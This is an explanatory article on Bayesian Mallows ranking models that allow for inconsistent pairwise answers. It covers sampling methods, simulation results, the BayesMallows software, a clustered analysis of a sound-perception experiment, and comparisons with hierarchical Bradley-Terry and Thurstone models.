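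In the middle column, the two explanations are equally probable, so the cycle provides no information about the ranking and the posterior equals the Mallows prior. This happens when β₁ = (n − 2) × β₀, which makes the log-odds of a correct answer β₀ × d. The assessor's answers then follow a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, and in any Bradley-Terry model the two directions of a cycle are equally likely.

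The 74% therefore depends on both the consensus and the assumption that mistakes are equally likely for every pair. An analyst who reports an individual ranking for someone with cyclic answers should check whether the ranking changes under a different mistake model.

### Sampling rankings by swapping items

With more than a few items, the sum over all rankings is too long to compute. As in the model for consistent answers, the computer treats each R_j as an unknown and samples it along with the other parameters. Crispino and colleagues repeat four updates:

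1. **Consensus.** Propose a new ρ by swapping two items, at most L* places apart, in the current one. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(−(α/n) × D)), where D is the resulting change in the total distance from ρ to all the individual rankings.
2. **Precision.** Propose a new α from a log-normal distribution around the current value. Accept or reject it based on its prior, the total distance and the ratio of the constants Z_n(α), raised to the power N.
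3. **Mistake probability.** Count the answers that contradict the current individual rankings and draw a new θ directly.
4. **Individual rankings.** For each assessor, propose a new R_j by swapping two items. Accept or reject it based on its distance from ρ and the number of that assessor's answers it contradicts.

The third update needs no accept-or-reject step, because a Beta prior combined with counts of right and wrong answers gives another Beta distribution. If K of the T answers contradict the current rankings, the new θ comes from a Beta distribution with parameters κ₁ + K and κ₂ + T − K, again cut off at 0.5. For example, if 40 assessors give 25 answers each, 100 of the 1,000 answers contradict the current rankings, and κ₁ = κ₂ = 1, the new θ will usually fall between 0.08 and 0.12. The full posterior for θ is wider than this, because K changes as the individual rankings change.

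The fourth update replaces the method that Vitelli and colleagues used, which moved an item only to places allowed by the transitive closure. A set of answers with a cycle has no usable closure, so the new method allows any ranking and penalises contradictions instead. The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

exp(−(α/n) × change in distance from ρ) × (θ/(1 − θ))^(change in contradicted answers).

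Crispino and colleagues illustrate this with five items, here relabelled A to E. An assessor chooses E over each of the other four, B over A, A over C, and C over B. The last three answers form a cycle. The assessor never compares D with A, B or C.

Suppose the assessor's current ranking is E, D, C, B, A. It contradicts one answer, A over C. Every ranking contradicts at least one answer because of the cycle, and 12 of the 120 possible rankings contradict exactly one. In these 12, E comes first, A, B and C follow in one of three orders, and D can take any of four places among them.

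The original example has two possible swaps. To evaluate them numerically, suppose the consensus is also (E, D, C, B, A), the distance is the footrule, α = 3 and θ = 0.1.

| Proposed ranking | Answers contradicted | Change in distance | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, C, D, B, A | 1 | +2 | exp(−1.2) = 30% |
| D, E, C, B, A | 2 | +2 | exp(−1.2) × 1/9 = 3.3% |

The first swap exchanges C and D, which the assessor never compared, so only the distance affects its acceptance. The second contradicts the assessor's choice of E over D, which makes acceptance nine times less likely.

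Small values of θ can slow the sampler down. In the three-item cycle, every swap from a ranking that contradicts one answer leads to a ranking that contradicts two. To get from A, B, C to B, C, A, the chain must pass through one of these less probable rankings. The extra contradiction multiplies the acceptance ratio by 1/9 if θ = 0.1 and by 1/99 if θ = 0.01. Longer swaps sometimes avoid the problem. In the five-item example, exchanging D and A gives E, A, C, B, D, which contradicts only one answer, but the sampler must allow swaps between items three places apart.

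Crispino and colleagues recommend inspecting the path of each parameter and the autocorrelation, which measures how slowly successive samples change. Computing time per round is proportional to the number of assessors. With more items, the chain needs more steps to converge, though each step takes no longer.

### Tests on simulated assessors

Crispino and colleagues tested the method on data simulated from the model with a constant θ and the footrule distance. The main experiments used 10 items. The standard setting was 40 assessors, α = 3, θ = 0.1 and an average of 25 of the 45 possible pairs per assessor. Each experiment varied one of these values.

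The estimated consensus was closer to the true one when there were more assessors, fewer mistakes, stronger agreement between assessors or more pairs per assessor. It was generally accurate even when assessors compared an average of 15 pairs each, a third of those possible. Adding assessors also improved accuracy when there were 15 or 25 items. With 25 items, each assessor compared about 50 of the 300 possible pairs.

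To test the individual rankings, they found the three items most likely to make up each assessor's top three and checked whether all three were in that assessor's true top five.

| Items | What varied | Values | Assessors who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Number of assessors | 20, 30, 60, 120 | 88%, 83%, 83%, 75% |
| 10 | Mistake probability θ | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 | 92.5%, 87.5%, 75%, 72.5% |
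| 10 | Precision α | 2, 4, 6 | 82.5%, 95%, 92.5% |
| 10 | Average pairs per assessor | 15, 25, 35 | 85%, 97.5%, 100% |
| 15 | Number of assessors | 50, 100, 150 | 65%, 58%, 60% |
| 25 | Number of assessors | 100, 150, 300 | 44%, 46%, 45% |

Three items chosen at random from 10 would pass 8% of the time, falling to 2% with 15 items and 0.4% with 25, so even the lowest figures are far above chance.

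Adding assessors improved the consensus but not these results, as we should expect from the model. New assessors provide information about ρ, α and θ, but once those are well known, only more answers from the same person can show how that person differs from the group.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The standard setting appears twice, among the values of θ and among the numbers of pairs, with success rates of 87.5% (35 of 40 assessors) and 97.5% (39 of 40). The drop from 88% to 75% as the number of assessors grew may therefore also be due to chance.

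The consensus would be a more useful benchmark than random choice. If everyone's tastes are similar, the group's top three will often fall within a person's top five, even if the analyst ignores that person's answers. Crispino and colleagues do not report this comparison, so the table does not show how much the individual answers contributed.

For one of the simulated data sets, they also calculated how well the model predicted the true order of pairs that an assessor had not compared. They judged the predictions very good for data in which about 10% of the answers were mistakes. The predictions were slightly better for assessors who had answered more questions and for those whose tastes were closer to the consensus.

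These tests fitted the same kind of model that had generated the data. They show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it performs when assessors have no ranking or their mistakes follow another pattern.

### A slope close to zero

Crispino and colleagues also simulated data from the logistic version, in which close items are easier to confuse, and fitted the same version to the data. The results were very similar to the earlier ones, and the posterior of the slope β₁ was concentrated near zero, so the fitted model was almost the same as the constant version. Unless the true slope was very small, the method failed to recover how the probability of a mistake depended on the closeness of the items.

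A likely reason is that the model can treat a mistake between neighbours as a difference of taste. Suppose an assessor ranks D just above E, as the consensus does, but mistakenly chooses E over D. With ten items and α = 3, swapping D and E in the estimated individual ranking adds 2 to the footrule distance, which makes the ranking exp(−0.6) = 0.55 times as probable. Keeping the ranking and treating the answer as a mistake multiplies the probability by 1/9 when θ = 0.1. If no other answer is affected, an unusual taste is therefore about five times as probable as a mistake under the model. Many mistakes between neighbours are attributed to taste in this way, but mistakes between distant items are harder to attribute to taste because they tend to conflict with other answers. The mistakes that the model still identifies are therefore less concentrated among close items than the real ones.

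A slope estimated near zero is therefore weak evidence that people confuse distant items as often as close ones. But it does suggest that the extra parameter barely changes estimates from data of this kind, which was the practical reason to prefer the constant version.

### The BayesMallows software

The R package *BayesMallows* implements only the constant model, which the developers added in January 2019, according to R-universe's *NEWS* (2026). In their 2020 article on the package, Sørensen and colleagues explain that the logistic model had given very similar results. The manual for version 2.2.7, from January 2026, still lists the constant model as the only alternative to assuming consistent answers. Version 2.3.0 passed the R Project's checks on 25 November 2026 (R Project, 2026).

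The software accepts complete rankings, partial rankings and pairwise answers, and supports six distances, including footrule and Kendall. Pairwise data need one row per answer, with columns for the assessor's number, the preferred item and the rejected item. Item numbers should start at 1 without gaps, because the software would treat a single comparison between items 29 and 30 as data on 30 items.

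Users have to turn the mistake model on by setting the option `error_model` to `"bernoulli"`. The default, `"none"`, does not allow inconsistent answers. Some other defaults, which Sørensen and colleagues describe in the manual, also deserve attention:

- The sampler swaps only neighbouring items in the individual rankings, which can make it slow to move between different explanations of a cycle. The option `swap_leap` allows longer swaps.
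- It runs for 2,000 iterations, which may be too few, and does not save the individual rankings unless the user asks for them.
- The prior for θ has κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 3, which favours low mistake rates. With the density that Crispino and colleagues define, its mean is about 0.20. The manual prints the exponents as κ₁ and κ₂, without subtracting 1. That would give a mean of 0.27, which does not fit the manual's own remark that θ should be closer to 0 than to 0.5.

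The package includes two intransitive data sets for practice. One contains the answers from the listening experiment. The other is built from 12 people's rankings of 20 potatoes by apparent weight. Each ranking gives 190 pairwise answers, and each answer is reversed with probability 0.1. Users can check an analysis against the second data set because they know its true mistake rate and the original rankings.

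### One ranking and one mistake rate for everyone

The model assumes that every assessor has a complete ranking without ties. This is wrong for people whose preferences really are intransitive, and indifference causes a milder version of the same problem. Someone who likes B and C equally will choose between them at random, but the model assumes this person has a strict preference and reports it correctly more than half the time. If assessors can declare a tie, Crispino and colleagues suggest breaking it with a coin toss inside the sampler, so that the results average over both possible answers.

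They mention an alternative without a single ranking, which Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama proposed in 2015. In this model each assessor has several underlying orders, and contradictions arise because the assessor's answers come from different orders. This model would suit an adviser whose favourite meeting place depends on the day of the week.

The single θ is also a strong simplification. Suppose half the assessors make mistakes 2% of the time and the other half 18% of the time. The average is 10%, so the model multiplies the odds of a preference by 9 for every answer in its favour. The correct factor would be 49 for a careful assessor and 4.6 for a careless one. The model therefore pulls its estimates of careful assessors' preferences too strongly towards the consensus and gives too much weight to careless assessors' answers.

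An analyst could give each assessor a separate mistake probability, but 25 answers from one person provide little information about it. A compromise is to let the individual probabilities vary around a group average, so that people with many contradictions can have higher ones. In 2020, Sørensen and colleagues listed estimating the quality of individual assessors as a possible extension of the software. Even with the current model, an analyst can count how many of each person's answers contradict that person's sampled rankings. A count far above what θ predicts may indicate a careless assessor or someone who follows an intransitive rule.

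### Mistakes that come in groups

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the answers together. This assumes that, once the ranking is known, an assessor's mistake on one question has no effect on the next. The answers are still related, because they all depend on the same ranking.

This fits poorly with Crispino and colleagues' account of how mistakes arise. If an assessor works out a ranking along the way and forgets earlier comparisons, their mistake rate would change during the experiment. The order of the questions would then matter, but the likelihood does not include it. Birnbaum's finding that answers drift over repeated rounds raises a similar concern.

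Mistakes that share a cause can be more damaging. Suppose someone mishears sound B once, remembers it as much better than it is, and wrongly prefers it to three other sounds. Under the model, explaining this one lapse as error requires three independent mistakes, which have probability 0.1³ = 0.001 when θ = 0.1. The model will therefore probably favor a real preference for B. The three wrong answers may contain no cycle, in which case the analyst could not detect the problem from the data.

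Crispino and colleagues suggest letting the probability of a mistake depend on features of the items, such as the pitch and volume of sounds. Similar items would then be easier to confuse, even if they are far apart in the ranking. This could make the estimated mistake rates for particular pairs more accurate, but the mistakes would still be independent.

### Mistake or difference of taste?

Both a higher θ and a lower α make answers agree less with the consensus. To see how similar their effects can be, suppose each person answers only one question. Let p be the Mallows probability that a randomly chosen person ranks item i above item k. There are two ways for that person to report i over k: they prefer i and answer correctly, or they prefer k and make a mistake. The total probability is

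p × (1 − θ) + (1 − p) × θ = θ + (1 − 2θ) × p.

Mistakes pull every reported proportion towards one half. Even if the whole group prefers i, only a share 1 − θ of the answers will favour it. But since θ is below 0.5, in the long run most answers still favour the item that most people prefer.

Suppose the consensus is A, B, C and 70% of people report A over B. With Kendall distance, any of the following combinations would produce that figure:

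| Mistake probability θ | α/n | True share who rank A above B | Reported share, A over B | Reported share, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 80.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 75% | 70% | 79.2% |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 83% | 70% | 76.5% |
| 0.3 | No limit | 100% | 70% | 70% |

In the first row, people have different tastes and never make mistakes. In the last row, they all have the same taste and are wrong 30% of the time. The answers about A and B fit both explanations equally well.

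The last column shows that a second pair can help, because disagreement and mistakes have different effects on items that are further apart. But the differences are small, so even if the experimenter knew the 70% exactly, it would take roughly 3,000 answers about A and C to distinguish a mistake rate of zero from one of 10%. The calculation also assumes that tastes follow the Mallows model exactly. Under a different distribution of tastes, the same two percentages could imply a different θ.

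Several answers from the same person are much more informative. If someone with a fixed ranking answers all three questions about A, B and C, the answers form a cycle with probability θ × (1 − θ), regardless of the ranking or α. For the assessor who errs one time in five, this is the 16% calculated earlier. With θ = 0.1, 9% of people would give cyclic answers. With θ = 0 nobody would, because differences of taste alone cannot produce a cycle in one person's answers. Cycles are therefore the clearest evidence of mistakes in this model.

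The amount of this evidence depends on how many complete triads each assessor sees. Ten items give 45 possible questions, and an assessor who answers 15 of them at random will answer all three questions for only about four triads. With θ = 0.1, that gives an average of 0.35 circular triads per person, or about 14 in a group of 40. This may be enough to estimate the group's mistake rate roughly, but most assessors would have no circular triads, so it would be hard to tell which of them had made mistakes. With 25 questions, each assessor would complete about 19 triads. To separate mistakes from tastes, an experimenter could therefore choose pairs that form complete triads, or repeat some questions, instead of spreading the same number of questions as widely as possible.

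## 2019: forty-six listeners judge how human a sound is

Crispino and colleagues built their model for an experiment in which 46 listeners compared twelve sounds. Each listener heard a random 30 of the 66 possible pairs and picked the sound in each pair that better evoked human movement. The experiment did not repeat questions or arrange them in triads. Thirty-seven listeners contradicted themselves. The analysis divided the listeners into three groups, and one group's ranking is close to the reverse of another's.

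### A cellist's movement turned into sound

The researchers wanted to know whether people can recognise a human action from the way an unfamiliar sound moves through space. The question came from acousmatic music, which composers write for loudspeakers, so the audience cannot see what makes the sounds. The researchers recorded a cellist's down-bow stroke with high-speed motion tracking and used the data to control a computer-generated sound, including its position, volume and pitch, so listeners heard the movement of the bow but not the cello.

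Sound S1 conveys the movement as fully as possible. The other eleven change or remove something:

| Sound | Difference from S1 |
|---|---|
| S2 | Movement takes place in front of the listener |
| S3 | Mono, from one direction in front |
| S4 | Movement in space partly flattened |
| S5 | Movement in space flattened, leaving only the main changes of direction |
| S6 | No variation in volume |
| S7 | No variation in pitch |
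| S8 | No variation in pitch or volume |
| S9 | Like S4, with no variation in pitch or volume |
| S10 | Like S5, with no variation in pitch or volume |
| S11 | 30% slower |
| S12 | 50% slower |

The listeners ranged from musicologists to university students with no special training. After practising on three other sounds, they sat in the middle of the loudspeakers and noted their choices on a chart. They could ask to hear a pair again, but had to choose even when they found it difficult. Nobody told them that the movement came from a cellist. Afterwards they filled in two questionnaires, one on musical experience and one on their awareness of spatial sound.

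It is not surprising that four in five listeners contradicted themselves, because even fairly careful listeners would often do so. With a mistake rate of 10%, a listener would produce an average of 1.8 circular triads among the 20 or so they completed.

### One consensus ranking per cluster

Crispino and colleagues expected people to disagree about what makes a sound human. A single consensus ranking cannot represent opposing views, so they used a finite mixture of Mallows models. The analyst fixes the number of clusters, G, and each cluster g has its own consensus ranking ρ_g and precision α_g. Each listener belongs to one cluster, but the analyst does not know which. The mistake probability θ is the same for everyone.

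If we knew listener j's individual ranking R_j, the probability that they belong to cluster g would be proportional to

η_g × exp(−(α_g/n) × d(R_j, ρ_g)) / Z_n(α_g),

where η_g is the cluster's share of the population. The constant Z_n no longer cancels, because the clusters can have different precisions. Suppose there are two equally large clusters, one with consensus A, B, C and α/n = 1, the other with consensus B, C, A and α/n = 2. The ranking B, A, C is one pair away from both. Someone with this ranking belongs to the looser cluster with probability 63%, because departures from the consensus are more common there.

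Since R_j is unknown, the sampler repeats three steps. It assigns each listener to a cluster using these probabilities, updates each cluster's consensus and precision from its current members, and then updates each individual ranking using the listener's answers and current cluster. The share of samples in which a listener belongs to a cluster estimates their probability of membership. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so clusters 1 and 2 can swap labels partway through a run. Crispino and colleagues correct for this afterwards with Stephens's relabelling algorithm, published in 2000.

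They gave θ a uniform prior between 0 and 0.5 and each precision an exponential prior with mean 10. For the shares they used a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for proportions, with its parameter χ set to 20. This is a strong assumption that the clusters are similar in size, although they say it reflects their lack of precise prior knowledge. The prior has about the same effect as adding 20 imaginary listeners to each of the three clusters, or 60 in total, compared with 46 real listeners. Each share has a 95% prior probability of lying between about 22% and 46%.

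### Choosing three clusters from a plot

The analysts ran the model separately with one to seven clusters, using a million iterations each time after a burn-in of 200,000. Adding clusters generally improves the fit, so they could not simply choose the number that fitted best. Instead, they plotted two measures against the number of clusters:

- the total footrule distance between the individual rankings and the consensus rankings of their clusters
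- the number of answers that contradict the consensus ranking of the listener's cluster

Both measures fall as the number of clusters grows, so an analyst looks for an "elbow", the point after which more clusters bring little improvement. Crispino and colleagues saw an elbow at three clusters. They also preferred a small number because they had only 46 listeners. They tried the deviance information criterion, a standard score that balances fit against complexity, but its results were unstable, possibly because each listener had answered so few questions.

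### What each cluster listened for

| Cluster | Share (95% interval) | Precision α (95% interval) | Consensus ranking, most to least human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% (21–41%) | 2.66 (1.14–4.96) | S8, S10, S5, S9, S6, S4, S7, S11, S12, S2, S3, S1 |
| 2 | 33% (22–43%) | 5.16 (3.15–9.29) | S5, S4, S12, S2, S11, S3, S6, S1, S7, S9, S8, S10 |
| 3 | 37% (27–48%) | 5.32 (3.61–7.66) | S1, S7, S11, S2, S4, S12, S6, S3, S5, S9, S8, S10 |

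The footrule distance between two random rankings of twelve items averages about 48, and the maximum is 72. The consensus rankings of clusters 2 and 3 are 32 apart, so they agree more than expected by chance. Cluster 1 is 60 from cluster 2 and 68 from cluster 3, which is almost a complete reversal. A single consensus ranking for all 46 people would have averaged opposite opinions.

Comparing six of the sounds can separate the effects of movement from those of pitch and volume. The six are three versions of the movement, each with and without variation in pitch and volume. The table gives their places in the three consensus rankings.

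| Movement in space | Pitch and volume | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (S1) | Vary | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Partly flattened (S4) | Vary | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattened (S5) | Vary | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Full (S8) | Constant | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Partly flattened (S9) | Constant | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Flattened (S10) | Constant | 2 | 12 | 12 |

Listeners in cluster 3 preferred to hear all the changes in sound that accompany movement in ordinary life. They ranked the full version first and the others lower as the movement became flatter or slower. Removing the variation in pitch lowered the sound by only one place (S7), but removing the variation in volume lowered it by six (S6). Listeners in cluster 2 also wanted pitch and volume to vary, but preferred calmer movement. They ranked S5, which has flattened movement, first and both slowed-down versions above the full version.

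Cluster 1 is harder to interpret. Removing the variation in pitch and volume moved all three versions up the cluster's ranking, so these listeners apparently found that variation distracting. Crispino and colleagues add that space mattered to the listeners, because S8, with its full movement, came first and the mono S3 came second to last. The rest of the ranking gives this little support, since the flattened S10 and S5 came second and third, while S1 and S2, which keep the full movement, came last and third from last.

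The article's argument about cluster 1 also assumes that S5 lacks pitch and volume variation, although the article's own list of sounds gives S5 both. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists both for S5. In conference slides from December 2018, Crispino and colleagues described one cluster as liking slower spatial variation, another as listening spatially, and the third as having a "negative preference for spatial motion". The third description can only fit cluster 1, so the slides contradict the article on whether these listeners valued movement.

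### Listener 30 and the effect of training

Most listeners had a high probability of belonging to one particular cluster, but members of the same cluster could still have quite different rankings. In cluster 1, the sounds S8, S10 and S5 each had a probability above 80% of being in the consensus top four. Listener 30 belonged to this cluster but very probably had S3 and S6 in their own top four, although S3 came eleventh in the consensus.

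The low precision of cluster 1 allows such differences. In cluster 1, swapping two neighbouring sounds in the consensus gives a ranking that is 64% as probable as the consensus, compared with about 42% in clusters 2 and 3. Cluster 1 may therefore include people who fitted neither of the tighter clusters, as well as people who shared its preference for constant pitch and volume.

Crispino and colleagues then compared the individual rankings with the questionnaires and found that listeners who were more aware of spatial sound, on a scale from 0 to 3, were more likely to have S1 and S7 in their top four. The researchers suggest that spatial listening is a skill that improves with training. However, they designed the five questions to measure awareness regardless of musical background, so the result does not show that training caused the difference. People who already listen this way may be more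 likely to take up work with spatial sound.

A separate score, the Ollen musical sophistication index, measured musical experience using 29 indicators. Listeners who scored above 500, the usual threshold for "more sophisticated", were more likely to put S8 and S10 in their bottom four. This suggests that experienced musicians hear variation in pitch and volume as a sign of a human source. The article shows both relationships in box plots but does not test whether they could be due to chance. The individual rankings are also estimates that the model pulls towards the consensus of each listener's cluster, so the plots partly compare clusters rather than 46 separate opinions.

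### Letting the model infer the number of clusters

An elbow is often hard to see, and two analysts can read the same plot differently. Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, avoid the plot by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of clusters. Their sampler reconsiders one assessor at a time. The assessor joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to

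(number of other members) × (Mallows probability of the assessor's ranking in that cluster),

and starts a new cluster with probability proportional to ψ × 1/n!.

The factor 1/n! is the probability of the assessor's ranking in a cluster about which nothing is yet known. If every consensus ranking is equally probable, every individual ranking is too, whatever the precision. The analyst chooses ψ, which controls how readily new clusters form.

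Suppose a cluster has ten other members, a consensus ranking of A, B, C, and α/n = 1 with Kendall distance. Someone who ranks the items C, B, A has a Mallows probability of 0.024 in this cluster, which, multiplied by the ten members, gives a weight of 0.24. If ψ = 1, a new cluster has a weight of 1/6, or 0.17, so this person has a 41% chance of starting one. If ψ = 0.025, the chance is only 1.7%.

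Clusters appear during the run and disappear when their last member leaves, so a label does not refer to the same group throughout. Zuccato and colleagues therefore record how often each pair of assessors shares a cluster and derive a single grouping from these frequencies. They then estimate each group's consensus and precision.

They tested the method on 60 simulated data sets, each with 100 assessors, 30 items and three clusters of 50, 25 and 25 people. In half of the data sets, the assessors ranked only their favourite items, about eight each. In the other half, they compared about 30 of the 435 possible pairs. The table shows how often the method found the right number of clusters in the 30 data sets of each kind.

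| Data | Dirichlet process, correct | Elbow, correct | Elbow, wrong | No clear elbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite items | 28 (93%) | 17 (57%) | 7 | 6 |
| Pairs | 26 (87%) | 10 (33%) | 11 | 9 |

When the Dirichlet process found three clusters, it also grouped the assessors about as accurately as a finite mixture with the number fixed at three. The elbow method's 33% rate is a reason for caution about the sound experiment, which also used sparse pairwise answers and had fewer than half as many people. But the listeners compared a much larger share of the possible pairs, 45% rather than 7%, so the rate may not apply to them.

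The analyst can still influence the new method's results by choosing ψ. Zuccato and colleagues note that a Dirichlet process often produces too many clusters, especially when ψ is large. In the simulations they set ψ to 0.025, which gives a prior expectation of only about 1.1 clusters among 100 people. This guards against finding too many clusters, but a different value could change the result, and readers cannot judge the choice by looking at a plot.

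The researchers also had to use judgement in their test on film ratings from 206 users. The elbow plot was compatible with two, six or eight clusters, while the Dirichlet process gave two clusters a posterior probability of about 98%. But the standard rule for turning the pairwise frequencies into a grouping did not produce a meaningful division into two, so the researchers switched to other clustering methods. The Dirichlet process and a two-cluster finite mixture predicted missing preferences equally well, giving the correct answer an average probability of 68%. The current sampler for the Dirichlet process is slower than the one for finite mixtures.

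The method accepts only transitive answers, so it would give zero likelihood to the answers of 37 of the 46 listeners. Adding a mistake probability looks feasible because the step that assigns people to clusters uses only their sampled individual rankings, which the mistake model also produces.

### Five or six clusters in the same data

Li and colleagues reanalysed the sound data in June 2026 with a Dirichlet process prior and a model that allows for contradictory answers. The model gives each cluster of listeners a partial order, which can leave two sounds unranked relative to each other. One version of the model produced five clusters, with 18, 14, 7, 4 and 3 listeners. Another version, which assumes people choose in a different way, produced six, with 16, 14, 5, 4, 4 and 3.

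The prior partly explains why these numbers are higher than three. Li and colleagues set the equivalent of ψ to 0.8, which makes the expected number of clusters among 46 people nearly four under the prior. Both versions place about two-thirds of the listeners in two large clusters and the rest in clusters of seven or fewer. Each person gave 30 answers, so a cluster of three people is based on only 90.

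They also fitted two mixtures with three clusters each, one of Mallows models and one of Plackett-Luce models, which are equivalent to Bradley-Terry models for pairwise comparisons. The two mixtures put 37 of the 46 listeners in matching clusters, and matching clusters had similar rankings, with correlations of 0.98, 0.83 and 0.85. The choice of model therefore affects the clusters' rankings less than it affects which listeners are in each cluster.

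There is no true ranking to check these results against. S1 is the most faithful version of the cellist's movement, but listeners were asked which sound better evoked human movement, so choosing S10 was not wrong. The models can still be compared by how well they predict answers. Li and colleagues used WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data from the same source. Lower values are better.

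| Model | WAIC |
|---|---|
| Partial orders, five clusters | 1,594 |
| Plackett-Luce, three clusters | 2,047 |
| Mallows, three clusters | 3,182 |

Li and colleagues conclude that their model predicts best, but coin tosses would also score better than both three-cluster mixtures. Giving each of the 1,380 answers a probability of one half produces a score of 2 × 1,380 × ln 2, or about 1,913. A Mallows model that allows for mistakes should not do much worse, because its mistake probability θ can always rise towards one half. The score of 3,182 therefore probably reflects a problem with the fit or the calculation. A diagnostic for a closely related score flagged 775 of the 1,380 answers as unreliable under the Mallows mixture, and Li and colleagues advise caution about that related score. The comparison is good evidence that partial orders predict better than chance, but weak evidence that they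 predict better than the model of Crispino and colleagues. A more direct test would hide a few answers from each listener, fit both models to the rest and count how many hidden answers each predicts correctly.

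## 2001 to 2026: giving each assessor scores or a partial order instead of a ranking

An assessor's ranking records which of two items they preferred, but not by how much. Several models represent the strength of preference by giving every item a separate score for each assessor. Others assume less than a single ranking, either by letting an assessor switch between several orders or by leaving some pairs of items unranked.

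### Bradley-Terry scores for each person

An anonymous referee suggested a two-level Bradley-Terry model to Crispino and colleagues as an alternative to theirs. On the first level, assessor j has a personal score u_ji for each item i and chooses item i over item k with probability

p_j(i, k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_ji − u_jk))).

On the second level, the personal scores vary around shared ones:

u_ji ~ Normal(u_i, σ²), independently for each assessor and item.

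u_i is the group's score for the item, on the logarithmic scale, and σ measures how much tastes differ. If σ is zero, all assessors have the same scores and the model reduces to the basic 1952 model. A Bayesian analysis adds priors for the group's scores and for σ. To rank the items for one assessor, the analyst sorts that assessor's scores in each posterior sample and counts how often each order occurs.

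This model has no separate mistake probability. As in the basic model, cycles occur because every choice is partly random. Doubling the gaps between an assessor's scores leaves their ranking unchanged but makes them contradict it less often, so the model can represent both careful and careless assessors.

A cycle therefore has a different effect than in the Mallows model. Take shared scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, with σ = 1. An assessor's most probable personal scores are then:

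| Assessor's answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 1.29 | 0 | −1.29 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0.59 | 0 | −0.59 |

Both cycles move the scores closer together by the same amount without changing their order. In the earlier Mallows example with a constant mistake rate, the ranking A, B, C had a probability of 74% after the first cycle but 12% after the reverse cycle. The evidence that people make more mistakes between close items favours the scores on this point.

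### Thurstone models with random effects

Ulf Böckenholt and his co-authors extended Thurstone's model in a similar way, in a series of papers that includes two from 2001. In a simple model of this kind, assessor j chooses item i over item k when

(u_i + v_ji) − (u_k + v_jk) + ε_jik > 0.

The random effect v_ji is assessor j's lasting departure from the group's opinion of item i, and has variance σ². The error ε_jik, with variance ω², is drawn separately for each comparison. Both are normally distributed. Sorting the items by u_i + v_ji gives the assessor's ranking.

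The lasting part makes one person's answers resemble each other, and the new part makes them contradict each other. The table shows both effects for three items that are equally popular in the group.

| Variation | People who choose A over both B and C | People whose answers form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Only new errors (σ = 0) | 25% | 25% |
| Equal amounts (σ = ω) | 30% | 8.8% |
| Only lasting tastes (ω = 0) | 33% | 0% |

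Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, says that models of this kind are more realistic than those that treat all answers as independent, but numerically difficult to use. Every answer an assessor gives about A depends on the same unknown v_jA, so the probability of the assessor's answers is not a simple product, and computing it requires averaging over all the assessor's random effects at once. Cattelan explores a shortcut called pairwise likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of the answers taken two at a time.

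Some of Böckenholt's versions also let people judge items on several aspects. Crispino and colleagues point out that these studies used repeated comparisons and had every assessor compare all the items. The 46 listeners saw fewer than half the pairs, and no pair twice.

### An item that never loses

When answers are sparse, an item may have no finite maximum-likelihood score. Suppose A beats B once and C once, while B and C each beat the other once. B and C then have equal scores, which we can set to μ = 1, and the probability of A's two wins is (μ_A/(μ_A + 1))². This is 25% if μ_A = 1, 81% if μ_A = 9 and 98% if μ_A = 99. Raising μ_A always increases this probability, so no finite value maximizes it.

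L. R. Ford stated the general condition for finite shared scores in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two non-empty sets, each set must contain an item that some assessor preferred to an item in the other set. The example fails this condition because nobody preferred B or C to A. One answer of "B over A" from any assessor would make the shared scores finite.

The condition is much harder to meet for one person's scores. If an assessor answers each question once and never contradicts themself, at least one item never loses, so that assessor has no finite scores of their own. The assessor with the three-item cycle does have finite scores.

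The hierarchical model's prior keeps the personal scores finite, but it also largely determines how far apart they are. The next table is for an assessor who chose A over B, B over C and A over C, in a group that likes the three items equally. It gives the chance that this assessor would repeat two of the choices, calculated from the assessor's most probable scores.

| Spread of tastes, σ | A over B again | A over C again |
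|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 77% |
| 3 | 84% | 97% |
| No prior | 100% | 100% |

The same three answers can indicate near-indifference or a firm preference. If the group strongly preferred C, σ would also determine whether the assessor's estimated order followed the group or the assessor's own answers. A large group helps to estimate σ only if each member answers several related questions. Crispino and colleagues conclude that, when the data fail Ford's condition, analysts should check how much their results change under other priors.

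The Mallows model avoids infinite values because an item's rank cannot be better than 1. An assessor who consistently prefers A to everything else ranks A first.

### Nineteen questions about potatoes

In *Model-based learning from preference data*, Liu, Crispino and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches using the 12 people's rankings of 20 potatoes. They gave the models between 10% and 100% of each person's 190 pairwise answers, chosen at random, and repeated this ten times.

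The first task was to recover the order of the potatoes' actual weights. The Mallows model was considerably more accurate than the basic Bradley-Terry model when each person contributed less than 30% of the pairs, and the two performed similarly when each person contributed more. With 20% of the pairs, the Mallows model's average squared error was below 2, which corresponds to a typical error of less than one and a half places.

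The second task was to name the three potatoes that each person had ranked heaviest. Here the Bradley-Terry model was hierarchical, with gamma distributions for the personal scores instead of normal ones. With 10% of the pairs, or 19 answers per person, the Mallows model correctly named 2.5 of the three on average, and the hierarchical model named about 1.7. Random guessing would average 0.45. The hierarchical model needed about half the pairs, or 95 answers per person, to reach 2.5.

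Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from what each model has to fill in. The Mallows model fills in rankings, only a limited number of which agree with a person's answers, while the hierarchical model fills in scores on a continuous scale. When the models had all 190 answers, only one ranking was possible. The Mallows model returned it with certainty, but the hierarchical model still showed some variation around it.

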